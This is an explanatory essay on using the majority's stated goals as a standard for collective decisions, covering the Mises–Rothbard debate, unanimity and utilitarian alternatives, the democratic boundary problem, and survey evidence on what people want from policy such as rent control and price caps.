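# Using the Majority's Stated Goals as the Standard for Collective Decisions: Time Preference, Envy and Competing Values

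## The idea of judging policies by the goals most people hold

Governments, councils and committees make decisions for people who want different things. Under the majority standard, a collective decision is good if it serves the goals that most of the people counted say they have. An adviser who instead recommends a policy because they personally prefer its results gives people with other values no reason to accept it.

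Ludwig von Mises (1881–1973), a leading economist of the Austrian school, used a version of the rule that policies should be judged by the goals most people hold. He used it to defend laissez faire, an economy in which the state protects people against violence, fraud and foreign attack and does very little else. His American follower Murray Rothbard (1926–1995) accepted Mises's economics but wanted no state at all, and he thought the rule failed. Since the two men agreed about most of what markets and governments do, their disagreement comes down to values.

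The rule does not itself favour any political position. Someone who accepted it and believed that central planning makes most people healthier and richer would have to favour planning. Olsson (2015) similarly argues in *Austrian Economics as Political Philosophy* that the Austrian school's economics yields hardly any policy advice without an added ethical premise.

### Ends, means and rankings

An end is something a person wants for its own sake, and a means is something they want because they believe it will bring about an end. Mises (1949), in *Human Action*, notes that people blur the two in ordinary speech by also using "goal" for things they want only as steps toward something else.

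Whether a voter is mistaken to want a tariff can depend on the voter's goal. In *Theory and History*, Mises (1957) discusses David Ricardo's theory of comparative costs. According to the theory, countries produce more in total when each specialises in what it is relatively best at and trades for the rest. If the theory is right, a voter who wants a tariff to get more goods is mistaken about means. A voter who wants the same tariff so that the country can hold out in a war has not made that mistake, because, as Mises points out, the theory has no bearing on military independence.

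Evidence can settle a disagreement about means, at least in principle, but Mises held that it cannot settle one about ultimate ends. He considered wanting to be as rich as Croesus neither more nor less rational than wanting to be as poor as a Buddhist monk. In *Theory and History* he imagines trying to argue a Buddhist out of his creed by pointing to its bad effects. The Buddhist can answer that he considers those effects lesser evils, or no evils at all. A critic who does find an argument against an "ultimate" value is treating it as a means to some further value, and the same problem then applies to that value. Olsson places this position close to the emotivism of the philosopher A. J. Ayer, the view that moral statements express feelings and are neither true nor false. Olsson also complains, fairly, that Mises asserts his position far more than he defends it.

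Mises also believed that a person's values form a ranking and nothing more. Someone can prefer tea to coffee and coffee to water, but in his view it makes no sense to add that the first gap is twice the size of the second. Economists call such a preference ordinal, because it gives only an order (first, second, third). A cardinal measure would also give the distances. Mises wrote in *Human Action* that a judgment of value "arranges in a scale of degrees", and he denied that it measures anything.

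Anyone who believes that only rankings exist cannot justify adding up satisfactions, even for two people. For example, Anna wants a park on some vacant land and Ben wants a car park. If each person's first choice scores 2 and their second scores 1, the two options tie at 3. But 20 and 1 describe Anna's ranking just as well as 2 and 1 do, and with those numbers the park wins by 21 to 3, although her preferences have not changed. In general, if a function *u* represents a ranking, so does *f*(*u*) for every strictly increasing function *f*. When two people disagree, applying a suitable *f* to one person's numbers will make the total favour that person's choice.

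Mises had a political reason to keep judging policies despite these beliefs. He argues that people who derive their morality from revelation or destiny cannot settle their differences by argument, since each party is certain of its own creed, and in the end they can only resort to force. If advisers accept people's goals as given, much of politics becomes a dispute about causes and effects, which people can conduct peacefully.

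Mises also had a professional reason. The sociologist Max Weber had asked scientists to describe what is and to keep their views about what should be out of their science, an ideal known as value freedom. *Is the Austrian School Value Free?* (2023) lists Mises and Rothbard among the central Austrian economists who declared their allegiance to this ideal, but argues that the school's economics still contains value judgments. An economist who follows the ideal needs a way to call a policy bad without relying on personal taste, and Mises found two.

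### A measure that defeats its own purpose

Suppose the supporters of a measure *a* recommend it because they expect the result *p*, but an economist finds that it produces *g* instead, which the supporters themselves dislike. An economist who then calls *a* a bad measure, Mises writes, "does not pronounce a judgment of value". "Bad" here means "unsuitable from the point of view of people who want *p*". On this account, an economist who calls minimum wages a bad policy is claiming that their effects run against the purpose of those who recommend them. *Theory and History* compares this to medicine, where a physician calls a treatment good because the physician takes the end, curing the patient, for granted.

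Philosophers call advice of the form "if you want this, do that" a hypothetical imperative. It is neutral in the sense that the same theory can serve opposite goals. Mises's *Epistemological Problems of Economics* remarks that someone who wanted people to become poorer could learn everything necessary from the theory of free trade and would only have to apply it in reverse.

The argument from self-defeat requires knowing what a policy's supporters want and how they would feel about its actual effects. Rothbard doubted that Mises knew either, since some supporters of price controls may welcome the shortages that follow. Even with perfect information, the argument cannot fault a policy that gives its supporters what they want. If farmers support a grain tariff because they want higher grain prices, and prices rise, the tariff succeeds by their standard. Townspeople who pay more for bread have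 a complaint, but an adviser needs a further premise about whose goals matter to count it against the tariff.

### A goal that most people share

Mises thought economics was neutral, but he wrote that liberalism, as a political doctrine, "is not neutral with regard to values". By liberalism he meant the nineteenth-century doctrine of free enterprise, representative government and equality before the law. It is based on the assumption that "all men or at least the majority of people" share certain preferences. They "prefer life to death, health to sickness, nourishment to starvation, abundance to poverty", and liberalism is a doctrine about how to get the things they prefer.

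Rothbard discusses this passage in chapter 26 of *The Ethics of Liberty*, which the Mises Institute also publishes in Mises Daily as *Utilitarian Free-Market Economics*. On his reading, Mises is no longer speaking as a scientist but as a citizen, and permits himself a single value judgment, that the majority of the public should attain its goals. Mises is more guarded in *Human Action*, where he denies that liberals tell anyone what to strive for and says that their teachings are valid only for people who share these valuations. But Olsson also thinks that Mises needs a value judgment here, and finds two: that people's preferences are what counts, and that the majority's preferences are the ones to follow.

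The argument has a value premise (it is good that most people attain their goals), a premise about what those goals are (life, health, abundance) and a causal premise (laissez faire delivers them better than any other system). The value premise is the majority standard itself. Each premise can fail even if the others hold. An economist could accept the majority standard, agree that people want abundance, and disagree with Mises only about the causal premise.

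Mises offers one main piece of evidence for the premise about goals. Every political party, he says, promises its followers a life of plenty, whatever else it stands for, and none has dared to tell them that its programme will make them poorer. This shows that abundance is popular, but the case for complete laissez faire requires that people would choose it over everything else. Olsson asks a better question, which is how much material gain people would give up for other things. A majority might want to ban paid work for children under fifteen, and to pay poor parents so that they can send their children to school, knowing that this leaves everyone with a little less to spend. As Olsson notes, Mises was willing to allow fire regulations that raise the cost of production, provided that somebody has weighed the cost against the danger. Once he accepts that kind of weighing, the fact that most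 people want abundance gives much less support to complete laissez faire.

Mises also leaves some doubt about what the adviser is supposed to give people. He often uses "happiness" in a purely formal sense, in which a happy person is simply one who has attained his ends. Elsewhere he seems to care about the feeling that comes with success, and Olsson suggests that he may have settled for preferences because nobody can compare one person's feelings with another's. The two readings lead to different advice when people want things that make them miserable. A reliable way of measuring happiness would make the majority standard obsolete if preferences are only a stand-in for happiness, but would not affect it if they matter in themselves.

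Mises did not confuse the majority standard with majority rule. Majority rule is a way of choosing policies, which are means, while the majority standard takes only its ends from the majority. A policy can therefore win a vote and still fail the standard if it frustrates what the voters were trying to achieve. Liberals, as Mises puts it, do not think majorities "godlike and infallible". When voters back a harmful policy, the remedy he allows is to try to change their minds.

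One weakness in Mises's argument is that voters in most democracies have kept choosing far more government than he recommended. Either they are mistaken about which policies serve their goals, as he believed, or he was mistaken about what their goals are. The votes alone fit both explanations equally well.

### Rothbard's objection and his alternative

Rothbard grants that Mises, speaking as a citizen, no longer contradicts himself, but he objects to where the position leads. Suppose most people know the economic consequences of a policy and choose it anyway, for some goal other than prosperity. They may care more about the next few years than about the decades after. They may resent the rich, or prefer a more rural country to a wealthier one, like the Swiss voters who agreed to subsidise their farmers. In the worst case, they want to kill a minority they hate. Someone whose only value judgment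 is that the majority should get what it wants has no grounds for objecting to any of this, because the majority has made no mistake. Rothbard concludes in Mises Daily that a defender of liberty cannot be "a methodological slave to every goal" that most people happen to have.

He also thinks that the rule's users never defend its assumptions that the wishes of the majority should prevail over those of the minority and that each person should count for one. A user of the standard has to accept both as value judgments. The rule therefore reduces the number of values an adviser brings along but does not eliminate them.

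Rothbard instead wants an objective ethics, one that holds whether or not anybody agrees with it, with liberty as its overriding value. In *Praxeology, Value Judgments, and Public Policy* (praxeology is Mises's name for the general theory of human action), Rothbard (1976) presents only two possibilities. Either reason can establish standards for judging people's values, or every value judgment is ultimately a matter of individual whim. He takes the fact that people change their values when others argue with them as a sign that such standards exist. This is weak evidence, because an argument can change someone's values by correcting a factual belief or arousing sympathy, and both can happen even if there are no moral truths to discover.

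To serve Rothbard's purpose, an objective ethics would have to establish that some moral claims are true whatever anyone prefers, that a ban on coercion is one of them, and that this ban outranks whatever else a majority might want. Olsson examines Rothbard's attempt in detail. Rothbard begins with a Robinson Crusoe, alone on an island, who controls his own body, has to use his reason to survive, and comes to control a piece of land by working it. Rothbard calls this control ownership. When other people arrive, he moves from ownership in the sense of control to a *right* of ownership, and Olsson can find no argument for this step.

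Rothbard says that coercion violates human nature. But people coerce one another constantly, so "nature" cannot mean what human beings do, and if it means what they should do, the argument assumes its conclusion. He also says that an aggressor lives as a parasite and that a world of parasites would starve. Olsson answers that some people have lived at the expense of others throughout most of recorded history. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a disciple of Rothbard's, tried a different proof. He claimed that whoever argues must control his own body, so nobody can argue against self-ownership without contradicting himself. Olsson replies that even if arguing does presuppose self-ownership, people still need a reason to let the rules of argument decide how they should live.

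If these proofs fail, people can still hold the ban on coercion as a moral conviction, and Olsson does not object to their doing so. The ban then has the same status as the conviction that most people should attain their goals. Rothbard has shown that the majority standard has serious drawbacks for those who adopt it, but he has not provided the proof that would let them avoid these drawbacks. They could still restrict the standard, for example by refusing to count certain wishes, as long as they admit that each restriction is a further value judgment of their own.

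### Did Rothbard misread Mises?

The economist J. Patrick Gunning thinks Rothbard's objection rests on a misreading of Mises. Rothbard had treated the passage about the measure *a* and the result *p* as a claim that all supporters of a policy will turn against it once they understand it. In Gunning's reading (2005, *How to Be a Value-free Advocate of Laissez Faire*), Mises says only that if someone names a policy and the goal it should achieve, an economist can check whether the policy will achieve that goal. Mises did not need to guess anybody's goal, because he took it from the advocates' own arguments.

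Gunning argues more broadly that Mises was comparing three ideologies rather than judging particular laws. These were liberalism, socialism and interventionism (the belief in a private economy that the government steers by repeated interference). Followers of all three promise people a better supply of food, clothes and homes. Mises could therefore use this shared promise as his standard and conclude that laissez faire fulfils it, without making any value judgment about majorities. He knew that some people, such as ascetics, have other ends, but he set them aside because none of the three ideologies represents them. A critic who rejects material progress as the standard therefore disagrees with socialists and interventionists as much as with Mises. Block criticised Gunning's paper in *Value Freedom, Laissez Faire, Mises, and Rothbard* (2005), and Gunning replied in *Did Mises Err?* (2005)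 that Mises had neither overlooked people's other goals nor based his case on utilitarian welfare principles.

Much supports this reading of *Human Action*, and it answers some of Rothbard's criticisms of Mises, but it does so by narrowing Mises's claim. Comparing whole systems by a single agreed goal does not settle what to do about a particular law when people want prosperity and something else as well. Gunning concedes that Mises never dealt in depth with a wide range of such policies.

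Mises sometimes went beyond the goals that people had announced. In *Theory and History* he has economists tell egalitarians that equal living standards will bring "effects which you yourselves deem more undesirable than inequality". This is a claim about how egalitarians rank equality against its harmful effects. A party programme that promises both equality and plenty does not show that ranking, so Mises must be supplying it himself.

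R. A. Gonce, by contrast, took Mises to be a natural-law thinker, someone who derives what people ought to do from human nature. Rothbard (1980) rejected this reading in *Ludwig von Mises and Natural Law*, pointing to Mises's many hostile remarks about natural law. Nothing in the passages on ultimate ends suggests that Rothbard was wrong.

### Do people's interests agree?

Mises also dealt with conflicts between people by denying that they go very deep. He taught that the "rightly understood" interests of all members of a market society are in harmony, and by "rightly understood" he meant "in the long run". Oliver (1960), in *Von Mises on the Harmony of Interests*, explains why so much of Mises's argument depends on this doctrine. Mises rejected every ethics except the utilitarian kind, but he also denied that anyone can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. He therefore could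 not call a policy good because some people gain more than others lose, and had to show instead that hardly anyone loses in the long run.

Oliver went through Mises's books to find out what "harmony" means in them and came back with seven different things.

| What "harmony" means | Does it need comparisons between persons? | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains from the division of labour and from civilised society | No | Most policies leave society standing, so it seldom decides between them |
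| No class or nation can gain at the expense of another | Yes, among the members of each group | Some members of a class gain while others lose |
| Laissez faire is a natural order, so nothing in keeping with it can injure anyone | No | It is true by definition |
| Under laissez faire, with no departure possible, almost nobody can gain at others' expense | No | A departure might still help some people |
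| Working out total welfare takes comparisons within classes only | Yes, within classes | Mises rules out comparisons without making this exception |
| An overwhelming majority gain and lose together | Yes, unless the losers are extremely few | The losers may lose a great deal |
| Almost nobody can gain at others' expense | No | Mises gives examples of people who do |

The last meaning would justify laissez faire without any comparisons, but Mises's own examples count against it. He says that some British manufacturers suffered when their country gave up protection, and that immigration barriers keep up the wages of the workers they protect. Oliver allows that the distinction between short run and long run might remove some of these contradictions, but thinks certain restrictions could benefit quite a few people for a very long time. The weaker meanings either require the comparisons that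 Mises forbids or do not lead to a policy.

The row about an overwhelming majority is the important one for the majority standard. Oliver suspects that Mises often had this in mind, as a conservative version of the slogan "the greatest good of the greatest number" with all the emphasis on "number". But he doubts that Mises would have accepted a policy merely because it helped most people, without considering how much it helped them and how badly it hurt the rest, unless the rest were a tiny fraction. If 51 people in a hundred each gain a little and 49 each lose their livelihood, the policy still benefits the majority. Anyone who finds that intolerable is already comparing some people's gains with other people's losses.

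Oliver also noticed that Mises did not accept every end that people might have. Mises disregarded the wish to preserve a caste system, suppress a racial minority, seek military adventure or hold arbitrary power. This makes him more decent than he appears in Rothbard's objection, but it makes his theory less consistent, since someone who holds that ultimate ends are beyond criticism has no theoretical reason to exclude some of them.

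### Unanimity and adding up

Two other standards compete with the majority standard, and economists have used both for longer. Under the unanimity principle, or Pareto principle, a change is good if at least one person gains by their own judgment and nobody loses. Applying it requires only each person's ranking of the options, with no comparison between people. The best-known advocate of applying it to politics was the economist James Buchanan, who looked for changes that everyone, or nearly everyone, could agree to.

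The principle takes what people have now as its starting point, since that determines whether a change makes them worse off, and it provides no way to judge whether they should have it. In practice, it gives a veto to everyone who benefits from present arrangements, however those arrangements came about. Rothbard argues this forcefully in Mises Daily, and quotes Buchanan admitting that he defended the status quo without liking it, because he was unwilling to discuss changes other than contractual ones.

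Some economists loosen the principle by asking whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Rothbard objects that nobody can tell how large the compensation should be. If a railway covers a farmer's land in smoke, the farmer may value the land far above its market price, and he may exaggerate if asked. Compensation also takes existing property rights for granted. Rothbard recalls that when the British Parliament debated paying slave owners for the loss of their slaves, Benjamin Pearson said he had thought the slaves deserved compensation.

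The classical utilitarian method assigns each person *i* a number *u*ᵢ for how well off a policy leaves them, and picks the policy with the largest total, Σ*u*ᵢ. A great loss to one person can therefore outweigh small gains to many, which is impossible in a head count. The method relies on the strong assumption that the numbers measure amounts on a scale common to everybody. When they do not, the total becomes arbitrary, as the example of Anna and Ben shows.

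The majority standard, the unanimity principle and adding up can lead to different decisions. For example, a new road would save Anna and Ben some time every day, but Chloe would lose her home. If all three simply want to be better off, the road passes the majority standard, two to one, but fails the unanimity principle because of Chloe. Adding up requires someone to assign amounts to the gains and losses. If Anna and Ben each gain 1 and Chloe loses 10, the total is −8 and the road fails. If Anna and Ben would instead each lose 1 under a different plan and Chloe would gain 10, that plan fails both the majority standard and the unanimity principle but passes when the amounts are added up, with a total of +8.

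The majority standard thus asks for less information than adding up does, and it allows changes that a unanimity rule would block. In return it ignores how strongly people feel, and it offers a minority no protection beyond whatever the majority happens to want for it. It also assumes that somebody has already fixed the group whose heads are to count. To apply it to an actual decision, its user has to take these steps, in this order:

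1. Decide whose goals count.
2. Find out what those people want, and separate their ends from the means they happen to favour.
3. Combine their goals into one verdict.
4. Decide how gains now weigh against larger gains later, including when some people are more patient than others.
5. Decide whether to count wishes that others should be worse off.
6. Decide what to do when some of the goals have no common measure.

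## Deciding who is counted and finding out what they want

### Why a vote cannot settle who may vote

For elections, most countries count the adult citizens who live in them. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that where people live explains most of this, although children and most foreign residents can't vote and many citizens abroad can. He thinks living close together used to be a good reason for deciding things together, because neighbours affected one another more often, more deeply and more predictably than people who lived farther apart. But states now greatly affect people far away, for example by waging war or dumping surplus crops on foreign markets, so he no longer accepts distance as a reason for leaving those people out.

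An adviser who uses the majority standard can count the goals of people who have no vote, and whether they are counted can decide the verdict. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, imagines that the US government wants to resume nuclear tests in the open air. It can test in the Nevada desert, where the fallout would harm only Americans, or next to the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout to Mexicans. Americans would choose the border by a large majority in a referendum, and the border test also passes the majority standard if only their goals count.

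The boundary can also determine the result when nobody is behaving badly. For example, a city might propose charging drivers to enter its centre. The charge would affect three groups: 100 city residents, 50 commuters from the suburbs, and 60 people who live downwind and breathe the exhaust.

| Group | For the charge | Against | Total once this group counts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| City residents | 60 | 40 | 60 to 40 for |
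| Commuters | 10 | 40 | 80 to 70 against |
| People living downwind | 45 | 15 | 115 to 95 for |

The majority changes twice, although no individual changes their mind. Voting on the boundary would not help, because each electorate may vote to stay as it is. Suppose the question is whether to count the commuters, and everyone backs the boundary that gets them the result they want on the charge. If only city residents vote, the supporters of the charge keep the commuters out by 60 to 40. If the commuters vote as well, the opponents keep them in by 80 to 70.

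Philosophers call the question of who should be counted the "boundary problem." Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, explains that handing the decision to another body only postpones it, because somebody first has to decide who belongs to that body, and so on without end. The problem also comes up in practice. *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) mentions that many people thought suburban commuters should have had a vote in a decision about central Stockholm. As Arrhenius notes, a unionist and an Irish nationalist in Northern Ireland may both be dedicated democrats and still disagree about whose referendum would settle the country's future.

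Miller disagrees with philosophers who conclude that every boundary is arbitrary and that people may as well keep the ones they have, because redrawn boundaries have sometimes allowed democracy to work where it had not before. He also looks beyond the list of voters, suggesting that a mismatch between the people who decide and the people who live with the decision can disappear if the decision covers a different area or a different body takes it. The city in the example could charge only cars registered there, which would give the commuters much less reason to complain.

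### Counting everyone affected

The best-known answer to the question of who should be counted is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren traces it back at least to a rule of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini lists two rivals. The all-subjected principle gives a say to the people who have to obey the decision, and the affinity principle gives it to people who share national, social or cultural ties.

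The all-affected principle gives a vote to everyone a decision affects, but "affected" is hard to define. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, describes an argument that Goodin published in 2007. Suppose a town has money for either a clinic in the east or a road in the west, and each project would change life only in its own district. If the principle covers only people whose situation the decision actually changes, easterners should decide if the town picks the clinic and westerners should decide if it picks the road. Nobody could then know who may vote until the vote was over. The sensible fix is to include everyone the decision could possibly affect, which brings in both districts. But the town could also have spent the money on something else, such as famine relief abroad, so people in other countries would qualify too. Goodin accepts that, ideally, nearly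 every person on earth would have a vote on nearly every decision.

Goodin admits that this is impractical and wants institutions as close to it as possible. Lagerspetz objects that people liked the principle because they hoped it would settle where to draw boundaries, and on Goodin's reading it sets none. It also doesn't define what counts as coming close. If the whole world cannot decide something together, it does not follow that a nation should decide it rather than a village, because the reasons against involving the whole world may also apply to the whole nation.

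This objection is less serious for the majority standard than for a theory of voting rights. An adviser usually compares a fixed list of options and can count everyone whom at least one option would significantly affect. If the options are the clinic and the road, the adviser counts the people of both districts and nobody else. The weakness of this method is that the count depends on which options are listed, so anyone who leaves famine relief off the list also leaves the starving out of the count.

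Another objection is that people can have a lot at stake in a decision without having a claim to take part in it. Miller gives the example of job candidates, who care very much about a selection committee's decision but should not sit on the committee. They can, however, demand that it consider their interests properly. He therefore prefers the all-subjected principle for voting rights, at least where a government can force people to obey, because a vote gives them some protection against domination. But when we judge policies, the question is whose interests deserve proper consideration, and the all-subjected principle leaves out people whose interests plainly do. The Mexicans in the fallout, for example, do not have to obey American law. Arrhenius makes the same point about the Danes, who live just across the water from nuclear plants in southern Sweden but are not subject to the Swedish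 rules for maintaining them.

Counting too many people is also a problem. In an example that Lagerspetz discusses, a decision affects a thousand people, but a million others can vote on it too. Goodin thinks this does no harm because, if people vote only on their interests, the unaffected million will vote at random, their votes will cancel out, and the thousand will decide. Lagerspetz answers that real people also vote on prejudices, trivial interests and opinions about how others should live. If the million split 50.1 to 49.9 per cent, the larger side would lead by 2,000 votes, enough to win even if all the thousand voted against it.

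Goodin's reply has a problem even if the million have no opinions. If a million people each vote by tossing a coin, the difference between the two sides' totals has a standard deviation of 1,000, the square root of a million. The coin-tossers would therefore outvote a unanimous thousand about one time in six. It would be better if they abstained or the adviser didn't count them.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, propose weighting each vote only by how much the decision affects that person's interests. This deals with the problem of the million bystanders, but it requires somebody to measure how much one person has at stake compared with another. Mises liked the majority standard partly because it seemed to avoid such comparisons. A cut-off for "significantly affected" requires some of the same information, but only enough to separate people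 with a real stake from everyone else.

None of this produces a single correct boundary. Arrhenius suggests treating the all-affected principle as an ideal for judging institutions and not as a procedure for running them. This suits the majority standard, which is also a way of judging decisions. In a doubtful case, the adviser can work out the result for each plausible boundary. If the results are all the same, the dispute about who counts does not affect the conclusion. If they differ, as they do for the city's charge, anyone who reports only "what the majority wants" is hiding a choice of boundary. People not yet born are a harder case, because nobody can ask them what they want.

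### Asking about ends and asking about measures

Once the adviser knows whom to ask, the wording of the question matters. "Do you want a cap on the price of milk?" is about a measure, while "Do you want every family to be able to get milk?" is about something closer to an end. A person's answer to the first question depends on both their goal and their belief about what caps do, so two people with the same goal may disagree about the cap, and two people with opposite goals may both support it.

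In *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, the psychologist Baron (1996) describes a goal that depends on a mistake. Helen does not much like the taste of avocados, but she wants them because she believes they are healthy and low in calories. A friend who knows better and wants to give her a present should choose flowers, assuming she would enjoy them equally. Baron thinks people would want others to serve their real goals in such cases and ignore goals that come from false beliefs. The friend should go by Helen's informed preference, which is what she would want after learning the consequences of the options.

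Price control is the same kind of case on a larger scale, and Mises's argument from self-defeat can be applied to a single price. Suppose 100 families each buy a litre of milk a day at $2, and the government then caps the price at $1.50. Farmers with high costs stop selling, so only 80 litres reach the shops. At the lower price 120 families want a litre, so 40 go without. If the cap's supporters wanted more families to have milk, they have failed by their own standard, because fewer families have it than before.

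But the result depends on exactly how we describe their goal. Suppose each family only wants to pay less for its own milk. The cap gives 80 families what they want. Between 20 and 40 families lose milk they used to buy, depending on how many newcomers manage to get some. Unless the time spent queuing outweighs the savings, most of the 120 families are better off. A cap that creates a shortage can therefore fail to achieve the goal its supporters state publicly and still pass the majority standard if people's real goals are more selfish.

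Rothbard doubted that Mises knew what the supporters wanted. In Mises Daily, he lists several kinds of people who might welcome the shortage. A socialist may see the control as a step towards full collectivism. An egalitarian may be pleased that the rich can no longer buy more than the poor. Critics of "excessive affluence" may think people consume too much anyway, and others may hope for a well-paid job in the office that runs the controls. Rothbard adds that an economist can learn people's values only from what they do, and quotes Mises himself saying so.

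### What supporters do when they learn the consequences

Researchers can test part of this disagreement by telling people about the consequences and then asking again. Müller and Gsottbauer (2022), in *Why Do People Demand Rent Control?*, did this in a representative survey in Germany. They gave randomly chosen participants estimates of how rent control affects rents and the supply of housing, and told them about the consensus among economists against it. These participants changed their beliefs, and their demand for rent control fell. Left-wing participants changed their beliefs more than others, which closed about a quarter of the gap in support between left and right.

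So some supporters had been mistaken about means, as Mises would expect. The other three quarters of the gap are harder to interpret. Left and right may want different things, or they may still hold different beliefs, since a few sentences in a survey may not have changed their minds.

In a larger experiment, Dolls, Schüle and Windsteiger (2025) surveyed 18,000 people in Germany, also about rent control. Telling people about its undesirable effects on prices and supply lowered support, while telling them that it can keep low-income tenants from having to move away raised support. Both facts are relevant to the decision, so an adviser can push the "informed" majority in either direction by mentioning only one of them. The information had less effect on people with larger misperceptions. Dolls and colleagues connect this with people's tendency to judge how credible and politically neutral information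 is by what they already think.

*Public Support for Environmental Regulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which information did not change the policy preferences of German homeowners and landlords, who make most of the choices between heating systems. The sample was not representative, since no profile of this group exists to compare it with. Still, if people disagreed about regulation mainly because they disagreed about its effects, the information would probably have changed some preferences.

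In the laboratory market of *Why do Citizens Support Price Controls*, participants shopped for real money and chose between a free market and a price cap. Some read about the cap's effects and others experienced them. Both reduced support for the cap, experience considerably more, but many participants still supported it after living through the shortages. The researchers also varied whether a participant's choice would actually decide the regime. After bad outcomes, participants whose choice was decisive were less likely to endorse the cap. This counts against taking the continued support as evidence for Rothbard, because making the choice count should not have put participants off if they had enjoyed the shortages. The researchers' explanation is that people who favour government intervention get some satisfaction from believing that price controls help, and hold on to the belief more easily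 when it costs them nothing.

Other supporters of price controls are well informed and neither want shortages nor deny them. A City Journal article hostile to price controls describes an opinion piece in which the economist Neale Mahoney and the former White House adviser Bharat Ramamurti defend them as a reasonable response to high living costs. According to the article, the two concede that the supply of rental housing declined after San Francisco expanded rent control, and that the oil-price caps of 1973 led to shortages and long queues at petrol stations. Such supporters accept a shortage for the sake of something else. An adviser would have to know how much shortage they would tolerate before calling the policy a mistake by their own standard.

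Rothbard is therefore right that Mises cannot assume that all supporters would give up once they understood the economics. His other claim, that only action reveals what people want, is weaker. If it were true, Rothbard could no more know that anyone welcomes shortages than Mises could know that nobody does. Voting for a price cap is an action, but the socialist, the thrifty parent and the future bureaucrat all do it. To tell them apart, one needs to know what they believe the cap will do, and the easiest way to learn that is to ask them.

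Baron goes further and thinks the best measure of people's goals, at least in theory, is their own judgment of how good various outcomes would be, followed by their choices. He takes a conflict between someone's choices and the goals by which they judge outcomes as initial evidence that the choices are mistaken. That seems right for Helen, who keeps buying avocados, but it is less convincing for a man who says his health comes first and never sees a doctor, since he may be saying what he thinks he should.

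### What surveys show

People can easily claim that everything is important to them, so the better surveys make them choose. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate many aspects of their lives from 0 to 100 and then to choose between small changes. A respondent might choose between raising their family's happiness by 4 points and raising their own sense of purpose by 5, with everything else in their life staying the same. The main analysis uses 574,282 such choices by 896 people and covers 126 aspects.

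The method assumes that a person picks the change that is worth more to them. Apart from random error, they pick aspect *j* over aspect *k* when *M*ⱼΔ*w*ⱼ > *M*ₖΔ*w*ₖ, where *M* is the value of one extra point of an aspect and Δ*w* is the number of points on offer. Someone who prefers 2 points of health to 5 points of excitement values a point of health more than 2.5 times as much as a point of excitement. Having the person make many choices with different amounts narrows down the ratio.

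Family, money and health came out on top. Parents valued one point of their children's health as much as 67 points of an average aspect, by far the highest figure in the study. A point of life satisfaction, which many governments and researchers use as their main measure of well-being, was worth only about two average points. When the researchers grouped the aspects by the similarity of their descriptions, the groups differed widely:

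| Group of aspects | Value of one point (average aspect = 1) |
|---|---|
| Family health and well-being | 4.17 |
| Love and relationships | 3.60 |
| Financial security | 2.70 |
| Sleep | 1.04 |
| Social justice | 0.24 |
| Social trust | 0.21 |

The table partly supports Mises's list of what most people prefer. Health and abundance are on his list and both score well, but respondents put the greatest weight on their families, which he leaves out. The table measures how much respondents valued small changes from their circumstances in 2022, so it does not show that people would accept any policy that makes them richer. The respondents were also paid online workers who were more likely than other Americans to have a degree and less likely to have a high income. They differed a good deal from one another, and much more within demographic groups than between them, so an average may describe few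 actual people.

The main worry about such a survey is that respondents try to look good, for example by not admitting that they care more about out-earning their neighbours than about being generous. Benjamin and colleagues checked this by asking respondents whether someone might play down their wish for a given aspect to avoid looking bad. The answers explained about 15 per cent of the differences in value between aspects. Correcting for them barely changed the ranking (the rank correlation was 0.94), though having a higher income than other people moved up. The correction can only be rough, because it depends on respondents being honest about what other people would hide.

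People's answers also depend on whether they are choosing for themselves or as voters. An earlier survey of about 4,600 Americans, reported in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012), included some choices about the respondent's own life and others between two national policies that would affect everyone. Family, health and security ranked high in both. When respondents chose as voters, they also put great weight on political rights, compassion towards the poor and how moral other people are. The majority standard is used to judge collective decisions, which is a reason to prefer the answers people give as voters. But those answers include wishes about how other people should behave, which not everyone will want to count.

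Asking about happiness would not avoid these difficulties. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked people both what they would choose and which option would make them happier. The answers usually agreed, but sometimes people said they would choose the option they expected to be less happy with. Concerns about purpose, control over their lives, family happiness and social status helped explain why.

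### What choices and votes show

Choices have the advantage of showing what people will give up to get what they want. A man who drives two hours every weekend to see his mother shows this in a way that a tick on a form does not. But Norton (1994), in *Economists' Preferences and the Preferences of Economists*, points out that what people choose depends on their opportunities as well as their preferences. A family that leaves the city because of the rent has not shown that it prefers the suburbs. Economists often deal with this by assuming that preferences stay the same and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in opportunities. That may be useful for predicting what people will buy, but it assumes an answer to the question the adviser is asking.

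Economists also measure how much money people would pay for an outcome. Unlike a yes-or-no vote, this gives some idea of how strongly they want it. Basing decisions on this measure also gives the rich more influence, because they can pay more. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, discusses a case in which adding up willingness to pay would favour moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. He also criticises economists who study policy for often assuming that everyone wants the same things, and only for themselves, when they could find out what people want.

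A vote gives the rich and the poor the same weight, and a secret ballot lets people support things they would not defend in front of their neighbours. But a vote only records a choice among the measures on the ballot. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues add that voters often lack information about a policy's consequences and may be wrong about how it would make them feel. Anyone who wants to know voters' goals has to ask them further questions.

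### Hidden wishes and wishes that have shrunk

All these methods have trouble with people who hide their views. The economist Timur Kuran says people engage in "preference falsification" when they publicly claim to want something they do not want, because they would lose friends or a job, or suffer worse, if they told the truth. Each person who stays silent makes it more dangerous for others to speak, so a society can appear to support something that hardly anyone likes.

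Suppose all ten members of a village council privately want to abolish an expensive festival. Two of them will say so once one other person has, the third needs two others to go first, the fourth needs three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Nobody starts, so in a show of hands all ten support the festival. If one of the first two then becomes a little braver and speaks alone, the other joins in, then the third, and soon all ten oppose it, though their private wishes haven't changed. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

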